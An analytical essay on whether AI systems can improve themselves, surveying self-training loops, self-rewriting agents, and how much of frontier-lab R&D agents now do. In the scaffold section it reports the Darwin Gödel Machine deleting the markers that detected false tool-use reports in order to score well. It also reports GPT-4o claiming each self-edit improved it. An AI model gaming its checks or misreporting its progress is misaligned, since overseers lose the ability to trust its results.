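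So most of the gain came from text, but the weight updates also helped. With past attempts in its context, the agent looked fewer things up but often skipped checking the details of the current task. Reinforcement learning partly restored this checking, so in a small way the agent had learned to use its experience better. The streams were only 21 to 44 tasks long, far too short to show whether such gains would build on one another. Each setting also came with an automatic grader.

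### When companies train on conversations

People often reply that chat models do learn from their users, because companies train later models on user conversations. Many companies use feedback in some form. ByteDance, for example, said in June that feedback from users and developers helps guide the development of its Seed models, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026).

That loop depends on the company's staff, who decide which conversations to use, which answers to reward, and when the resulting model is good enough to release. The model that had the conversations stays the same until the company replaces it. If a user shows it a clever way to fix a database query today, a successor may learn the method months later or not at all.

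This loop could still be valuable, because better models attract more users, who provide more data for the next model. But most people ask chat models about things like emails and homework, and those conversations contain little information about how to build better AI. A laboratory's own researchers, who use models to write training code and run experiments, probably contribute much more to the next model than millions of ordinary conversations do.

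### Which "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Whether self-improvement is happening depends largely on the answer. If the self is a fixed set of weights, it can't improve without becoming a different set. If it is an agent together with its notes and tools, it can improve, sometimes by a lot, though so far the gains have levelled off. If it is a whole laboratory, with its staff, chips and models, it has been improving for years, and the dispute is about how much of the improvement comes from the models.

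Salvaggio also argues that a loop needs some signal to stand in for human judgment, and compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own speaker. The experiments partly support this. SEAL practised on questions with known answers, the game-playing agents had the rules and results of the games, and the models that Huang and colleagues tested got worse when they had only their own assessments to work from. But a loop without people can still get an outside signal. The rules of chess can show that a move was bad, and a proof checker can reject a false proof. Getting such a signal is harder for work such as choosing a research question, where no automatic check is nearly as good.

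Good's ultraintelligent machine designs another machine, so his argument doesn't require a lasting self. An intelligence explosion could still follow if every model in the chain had fixed weights and retained nothing from a conversation after it ended, as long as each model did enough of the work of building the next.

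## What happens when models train on their own output or rewrite their own tools

The simplest way for a model to help build its successor is to write some of the successor's training data. A program collects the model's answers, keeps the better ones, trains the successor on them, and repeats. Researchers have run loops like this since 2022, and have also run loops in which a model rewrites its scaffold or the code that trains it. Useful points of comparison are what changes each round, what stays fixed, where new information comes from, and whether the gains grow or flatten.

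Most of these loops improve a model quickly for a few rounds and then stall, usually because whatever judges the work is fixed or improves too slowly. A few loops from 2026 last much longer.

### Training on answers that turned out right

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with a large set of questions and correct answers, but only about ten worked solutions. Each round of their method has four steps:

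1. The model reads a question, along with the worked examples, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the reasoning only if the answer is right.
3. If the answer is wrong, the program gives the model the right one as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. It keeps any reasoning that gets there and deletes the hint.
4. The program trains a fresh copy of the original model on everything it kept, and this new model starts the next round.

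The model, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights. Its accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Training it on the answers alone, without reasoning, gave only 60.0%. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% when trained on answers alone.

This loop changes only the model's weights, while the questions and answer key stay fixed. The loop can go only so far because its new information comes from the key. Without hints, the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right, so progress ends when it stops solving new ones. Hints raised the common-sense score by a few points. Accuracy in school mathematics rose from 3.1% to 10.7% over dozens of rounds, but hints contributed little to that gain.

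Bad reasoning can also pass the check. A random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, and the next model then trains on the flawed reasoning behind it. The loop also needs a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak to start improving this way, even on arithmetic.

### A model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers to tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a letter of complaint. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each out of five. A program then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

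The same model is both writer and judge in this loop, so training changes both. The loop still had some outside help, since a fixed model wrote the prompts and another model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round of training.

The model won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before it trained on its own judgements, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its grading also improved, although it saw no further examples of grading. When it ranked two answers, it agreed with people 78.7% of the time at first, then 80.4% and 81.7%. A compounding loop needs this improvement, because a better judge produces better training data for the next round.

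However, the model's answers had more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which picked the winners, may have favored longer answers. The researchers' own blind comparisons agreed with GPT-4, but length can sway people too. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues thought the training mainly helped the model use what it already knew, and expected the gains to run out.

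Later work seems to support this expectation. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that over three rounds of a similar self-judging method, a smaller model's length-corrected win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes the problem to judges that stop improving, and describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading and trains on the result.

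### The gap between producing and checking

A model can learn from its own judgement only if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. One measure of it is how much the average accuracy of a model's answers rises after the model discards the ones it judges wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and its check accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The model keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the kept answers are right, 17 points more than before the check. Training on them should help. If the check accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, 40% of the kept answers would still be right, and the model would have nothing to learn from them.

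Real gaps can be much smaller than this. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured them on school mathematics, using seven sizes of one model family and eight ways of checking. The largest gap was 7.4 points. For the smallest model, most of the gaps were slightly negative, which means that checking usually made its results slightly worse. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the gap isn't universal and that it depends on the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of the producer and the checker.

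Training on the kept answers also shrinks the gap between how well the model checks answers and how well it produces them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats this gap as what drives improvement. In its equations, both skills improve but producing improves faster, so the gap shrinks exponentially and the model approaches a limit.

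Suppose a model scores 40 at producing answers and 60 at checking them. In each round, its producing score rises by half the gap between the two scores, and its checking score rises by a quarter of it. The gap shrinks from 20 to 15 to 11.25, and both scores approach 80. The ratio of each gain to the last, *k*, is 0.75, so the gains fade. If checking never improved, *k* would be 0.5 and the producing score would never pass 60. For *k* to reach 1, checking would have to improve as fast as producing.

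*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model can improve by training on answers it has checked itself. The test used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Google's Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training, and 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after one, two and three rounds. The gain per round shrank from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8, even though these are the best results from several settings.

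A single round of training with the true solutions gave 46.6% accuracy, higher than three rounds without them gave. Adding a round with true solutions after one self-checked round raised accuracy to 53.2%. So the model could still learn, and its own checking had limited its improvement.

Better checking can close much of the gap between training on a model's own answers and training on true solutions. A 12-billion-weight version of Gemma reached 52.8% when it criticised and revised its answers several times before training on them, compared with 53.6% when it trained on the true solutions. This method takes a lot of computing power, and it worked on puzzles with short, definite answers. With simple self-checking, a 1-billion-weight version improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%.

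### Problems a model sets itself

A computer can work out the right answer to some problems without anyone having written it down. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this to build a training loop that needs no outside set of questions. A model writes a short Python program and an input for it, and the computer runs the program to get the output. This gives the model three kinds of puzzle: predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

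The same model then tries to solve the puzzles, and Python checks its answers. The model also gets a reward for setting good puzzles. This reward is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a puzzle it solves in one try out of four earns 0.75, and one it solves in three out of four earns 0.25. Puzzles it always or never solves earn nothing. The puzzles therefore get harder as the model gets better, while the rules of Python stay fixed and provide the new information.

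The average score of a model with 7 billion weights on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although the practice puzzles involved only code. Larger models gained more, with average scores rising by 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tests similar to the practice puzzles, the smallest model levelled off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps. The "zero" in the title applies only to this stage of training, since all these models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

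Rewarding difficulty can produce problems that are hard but not useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a long run where one copy of a model wrote theorems and another tried to prove them in Lean. Over time, more than 80% of the theorems came to end in alternatives joined by "or", and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver proved many of these theorems but improved little on the target problems.

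The remedy was a third copy of the model, called the guide, which scores each invented problem for clarity and for relevance to a target that the solver hasn't yet proved. With the guide, a model with 7 billion weights proved more of the 3,323 targets after 200 rounds than a version with 671 billion weights did with four attempts at each.

That comparison favors the small model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each target, trained on the targets as it went, and got credit for any proof it found. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets, which left 1,346 of them unproved. The guided loop proved almost 10% of those, though it ran for longer. But the curve the researchers fitted to its progress levels off at 67.1% of the targets. They suggest that the guide, which never changes, would eventually have to be trained too.

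### Do the gains always flatten?

Many papers report only two or three rounds of training, too few to tell whether improvement continues. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) extended a run to six rounds and found that performance levelled off after the third. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), in which a model learns to write spreadsheet formulas, and *SCOPE* (2026), in which a model practises open-ended tasks such as writing research reports, both report longer runs. *R-Diverse* (2026) retested R-Zero, an earlier method in which a model sets itself mathematics problems and treats its most common answer as correct. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run with a judge that learns.

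| Loop | Tasks | Scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Logic puzzles | 31.0 at the start, then 40.7, 43.3, 44.1 |
| *SCOPE* | Research, planning and writing | 37.7 at the start, then 39.7, 41.9, 43.1, 43.9, 44.4, 44.8 |
| *FormulaSPIN* | Spreadsheet formulas | 63.4 rising to 69.1 over four rounds, then 68.9, 69.2 |
| R-Zero | Mathematics | 49.1 after round 3, 42.9 after round 5 |
| *R-Diverse* | Mathematics | Rises for all five rounds, to 52.6 |
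| Chu and colleagues | Tests with definite answers | 44.9 at the start, rising every round to 54.4 after ten |

The *SCOPE* scores rise every round, but from the second round on, each gain is roughly two thirds of the one before. If that pattern continued forever, the model would gain less than one more point in total. In *FormulaSPIN*, the model's own formulas became more accurate each round, which helped at first, but the model learned less from them as they approached the best it could do.

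J-Zero keeps improving for longer because its judge keeps learning. The judge trains on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how it was produced. Some pairs contain an answer from a model that practises solving problems and one from a model that practises only setting them. Others contain an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks and one written in a single go. The judge's own ratings don't decide which answer counts as better, so the loop is less likely to reinforce the judge's mistakes. When the researchers froze the judge, progress stalled after about three rounds.

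The labels were far from perfect. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers used as an independent check, rated the assembled answer better in only 21% of the first round's pairs, though this later rose to between 70% and 80%. The judge also started out as a model already trained to grade answers. The gains were steady but not necessarily compounding, and they averaged less than one point a round on models of at most 8 billion weights. *Tool-R0* (2026) similarly reports no sign of saturation in its larger model, but over only five rounds.

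*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two randomly initialized networks and no training data. One network writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the other network learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward when training on a program's output would push the second further in the direction it has recently been learning. This keeps the first from earning rewards for random noise, which is hard to predict but contains no pattern to learn.

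Neither network trained on any human text, yet the second got steadily better at predicting real text, images and music. The first began to produce known mathematical sequences. It generated a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas generating programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. A new learner also learned more from its later programs than from its earlier ones, so the first network was improving as a source of data.

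The researchers fitted this curve to the learner's loss:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here *C* is the computing power spent, *E* is a floor, and *A* and α are constants. The curve keeps falling toward the floor, but each further drop takes more computing power. If α were 0.1, halving the distance to the floor would take 1,024 times as much. The floor exists partly because a model can't learn facts such as the capital of Peru by practicing on invented programs. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world have to come from that world. Their networks had fewer than 25 million weights, so it's unclear whether the method would work on a large model.

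### Model collapse

These loops can also make a model lose facts it already has. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model trains only on the previous one's text, the output loses rare things first and eventually bears little resemblance to the original data. They called this model collapse.

Chance alone can make a model trained on another model's output lose rare information. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it writes a thousand documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, the successor never learns of the disease and can't pass it on. Real models also make errors, which later generations copy.

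The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data. Shumailov's team found much less damage when each generation kept 10% of the real data. In the example, 100 of every thousand documents would then be real, so the disease would have about a 10% chance of reappearing in the data in each generation even after it had vanished. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data, real and generated, and added more each time. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.65 times the first generation's.

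This reply seems correct to me, and it makes collapse a poor argument against an intelligence explosion, since a laboratory can keep its human-written text and check what it adds. But avoiding collapse only stops a model from getting worse, and the model still needs a source of new information to improve.

A milder kind of narrowing can happen even in loops with perfect checking. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with a common form of reinforcement learning, its attempts at a given theorem became nearly identical, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. The problem-setter earned no reward in either case and stopped learning. A different training rule kept the attempts varied.

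### Rewriting the scaffold

An agent can also improve by rewriting its own scaffold while its model's weights stay fixed. The best-known example is *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can prove that a change to a coding agent is an improvement, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests it.

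The Darwin Gödel Machine picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and scores the new version on programming tasks. If the new version works, it joins the archive. As *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* explains, the archive grows into a tree, so the search can follow several branches and return to an agent that looked unpromising earlier. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the score rose from about 20% to 50%. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, for example, and learned to review their own work.

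The improvements show some sign of compounding. A version in which the original agent made all the changes did worse, which suggests that later agents were better at improving agents. But the starting scaffold was very basic, and Anthropic's engineers had already reached 49% on SWE-bench with the same model and a handwritten scaffold, so the process mostly caught up with what people could do. Because the model's weights were fixed, its score probably could not have risen far above that.

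Later systems refine the search for better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because a mediocre agent can produce excellent ones. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

All these systems need a test that the agent can't easily cheat on. In one run, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored well by removing the markers its makers used to detect false reports of tool use. Having no test is worse. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o revised its own instructions about fifty times in a row. The instructions stayed between 200 and 300 words long while their vocabulary kept changing. The model described each edit as an improvement, but its behaviour wasn't getting better, and it had no way to find that out.

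### Rewriting the code beneath the model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs other than itself. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator that scores any new version. Language models suggest changes, a computer runs and scores the results, and the best correct programs become the starting points for more changes. The models' weights and the evaluator stay fixed, and the new information comes from running the code. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the kernels that run a model's calculations.

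One of those kernels helps train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses, so this is a feedback loop. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%.

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 81% of the original time, which saves 19%. For this to shorten the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must originally have taken up about 5% of the run, since 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened the run by only about 5%.

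Making this kernel 1% faster speeds up training by about 0.05%, which measures the strength of this link in the loop. Halving the length of the run would take about 69 successive cuts of 1%, and most of them would have to come from other parts of the program. A shorter run also doesn't make the resulting model more capable unless the laboratory uses the saved computing power for something useful.

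A 1% saving on a very large training run is still worth a lot of money. DeepMind also reported that the system cut the time its engineers needed to optimise a kernel from weeks to days, which may matter more for the pace of research.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy applied a similar method to a whole training program. An agent edited the code that trains a small language model, trained the model for five minutes, and measured its loss on text it hadn't seen. If the loss was lower, the agent kept the change. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. When Karpathy applied them to a larger model, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

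This saving is much larger than AlphaEvolve's, partly because the agent could change any part of the training program, not just one component. Experts had also worked far less on Karpathy's code than on Google's, so there were more improvements left to find. The changes carried over to a larger model, which is encouraging for the method because laboratories routinely test ideas on small models first. But some ideas that work on small models fail on models thousands of times larger, and five-minute training runs can't show which ones will.

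Karpathy's loop is also incomplete, because speeding up the training did not improve the agent doing the research. The agent ran on a commercial model from a large laboratory, while the models it trained were about as capable as GPT-2 and couldn't do research. The gains would feed back only if a laboratory's agents improved the program that trains their own successors.

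## How much of the work of building new models is done by language models

Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI already work on the code that trains their successors, which does not happen in Karpathy's loop. How much this matters depends on which parts of the work the agents do and which still need people.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. To build one, a laboratory has to choose which questions to study, design experiments, write code, run the training, judge the results and decide what to release. Judging by what the two companies have published, people and models divided this work roughly as follows in late 2026:

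| Step | What models do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggest ideas | Set the priorities |
| Designing experiments | Propose next steps, and sometimes design every experiment on a given problem | Choose the problem and the measure of success |
| Writing code | Write most of it | Direct and review it |
| Running training | Watch runs and find out why they crash | Oversee the runs and step in when agents get stuck |
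| Judging results | Analyse data and criticise drafts | Decide which results to trust |
| Deciding what to release | Look for bugs and other faults | Decide |

### Writing code and keeping it running

The most detailed figures come from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other programs rather than people.

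The share of code lines that Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer might spend a morning finding out why a training run is unstable and then fix it by changing one line, while Claude adds a thousand lines of routine tests. Line counts also leave out the work of deciding what the code should do.

Anthropic's other well-known figure has the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, but 2024 is cleaner because output was already climbing in 2025.) Anthropic writes that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Human review of all this code has also become a new bottleneck.

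Staff surveys don't settle the question. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

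METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a randomised pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The better model therefore made people faster at a task that AI laboratories do. However, the pilot covered only that task, and it compared the two models with each other, not with working without AI.

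In a similar test with no human participants, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

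As with Karpathy's program, the size of the speedup depends on how wasteful the starting code is. The code for a large training run has less waste left, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. In a footnote, Anthropic recommends comparing the results of different models, and by that measure the improvement in one year is very large.

Models also do a lot of the repair work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

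### Designing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

The agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who worked for roughly a week. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 points, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments themselves, ran them and shared their findings with one another.

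The agents look less impressive when compared by hours worked. They worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a normal week, and used around $18,000 of computing power. But a laboratory can easily run many agents at once, and $18,000 wouldn't hire twenty experts for a week.

A more serious limit is that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. Given a score, agents can try many ideas and keep whatever raises it. Anthropic also said the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models." One possible reason is that some of the gain came from fitting the method to the particular models in the experiment. In later work, agents handled the part of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and Anthropic reported early positive signs. It still planned to study this on production-grade models and warned that the agents' changes may have damaged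 abilities it had not measured.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in someone else's investigation. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. For each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher had taken a detour, showed a model everything up to that moment, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

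Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose the 129 moments in this comparison because the researcher had gone astray, which made the researcher's moves easier to improve on than usual. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

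Neither set shows how often a model has better judgement than a researcher, because ordinary research mixes good and bad moves in unknown proportions. If good and bad moves were equally common, and Mythos Preview also won 20% of the time on the good ones, it would win about 42% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments, but with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

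### Work with only high-level supervision

A more direct measure of automation is the share of work people hand over without following it closely. GovAI cites Anthropic's figure that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

The share of model-building work done by language models is difficult to interpret without knowing what counts as a unit of work. The same laboratory could have very different shares depending on whether it measures tasks, hours or cost. The share can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose a team does 100 tasks by itself, and keeps doing them after agents take on 35 more that nobody would have bothered with. The agents' share rises from zero to 26% of the tasks.

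In a survey of Anthropic's staff, most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, even though they used Claude in 60% of it. Of the work they did with Claude, 27% consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done. Such extra work can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

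OpenAI gives a similar account but uses different measures. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

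Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 workdays for each human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. That spending had begun to rise steeply in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that the staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

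Running time and spending measure the agents' effort rather than their results. Three agents that follow the same bad idea for a day add three agent-workdays to the total without producing anything useful. OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. Its agents succeeded at more of the staff's tasks in July than in January, including long ones. But over those months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

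OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code. By August, every category had grown, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Some teams had held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

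That last finding is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Deciding to drop a research direction may take one sentence, while writing the code to pursue it may take a hundred thousand tokens, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did all the planning. OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is much better evidence.

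### Shadow evaluations

OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that the model's system card, OpenAI's 81-page report on its abilities and risks, doesn't mention this. In their own study, they tested agents on research that has no automatic score.

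Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each question without the paper, and the agent could not look up the answer because no one had published it. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study.

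One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was relying on. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs, additional money for experiments and full access to the web. The authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

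The agents' engineering was very good. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents also began with hypotheses much like the researchers' own.

The agents then gave up on their best ideas too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the paper, called "a huge leap." AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent and with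 papers over the conference's page limit.

The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, although they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. This may be another generation-verification gap, where models judge work better than they produce it. If so, a laboratory could use the reviews to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers have good judgement or would reject nearly everything.

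Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach. The study also had no human comparison. The authors had spent months on their questions, and a good researcher with only six days might also have failed to write an acceptable paper, though probably not with half the budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved on to newer models, so the two rejections are evidence about the agents of mid-2026.

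### METR's tests of newer models

In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some difficult software tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, the model focused on the wrong measures of success and the wrong information. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement in Mythos 5.2 on tasks with checkable results. METR thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

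METR's broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 20 and presents evidence from tests of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement on some tasks and weaker performance on those that require judgement.

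In one of the tasks, a model had to design a new test of AI abilities, which METR's researchers then scored. This is close to choosing a research question, because the model has to work out what is worth measuring and whether the result would mean anything. The researchers found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but they rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

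The newer models are still weak at this kind of work, but they have improved a lot in a year. It is hard to know how quickly they will improve from here, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain difficult to establish. Improvement is also becoming harder to measure on tests with checkable answers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than before that the risk from automated research was low, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

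Other evidence suggests that benchmark scores overstate what models can do inside an AI laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, one extrapolated from benchmarks and the other based on the companies' records of their own staff's work. The benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as the other at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

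Staff probably give agents messy problems with missing background, while a benchmark task includes everything needed to solve it. This difference may explain some of the gap, and it makes the in-house figures more relevant to whether models can build their successors. However, a 33-fold gap would delay automation but not necessarily prevent it. If task lengths doubled every four months, a 33-fold increase would take about 20 months. Naam replies that OpenAI's in-house figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

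### Will people keep choosing the research directions?

Researchers often call the missing skill "research taste," which includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic agrees that people are still better at this, but doubts that it will hold AI back much. In an essay, it argues that big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only once every several years. It says that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this.

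Anthropic argues that even if Claude never developed good taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before, and progress would keep speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found faster progress at the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

The argument gives too little weight to the compute that experiments need. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which five would work, and enough compute to test 20. Picking at random would find one working idea on average, while a researcher whose picks work 15% of the time would find three. Even if agents wrote all the code for free, the laboratory could still test only 20 ideas, and choosing them well would still triple its progress. Choosing well would stop mattering only if agents cut the compute needed for each test to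 a fifth, so that the laboratory could test all 100 ideas.

Anthropic's experience fits the first case better. Its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Choosing well among them becomes more valuable when ideas and code are plentiful but computing power is limited.

Training models to choose research directions well may be difficult, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can score an attempt quickly, and a research direction may take months to produce results. Even then, the results may not show whether the direction was good, since it can fail because the idea was wrong, because researchers carried it out badly, or because the laboratory stopped too early.

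But laboratories are collecting better data for teaching this skill. Anthropic's test of next steps used real sessions whose outcomes a judge could see. A company with thousands of researchers and agents must have a huge number of such records, and it could use them for training as well as testing. This would teach a model to make good choices over the next few hours, but it's less clear that it would teach the model which problem to spend a year on, because there are far fewer examples of such choices.

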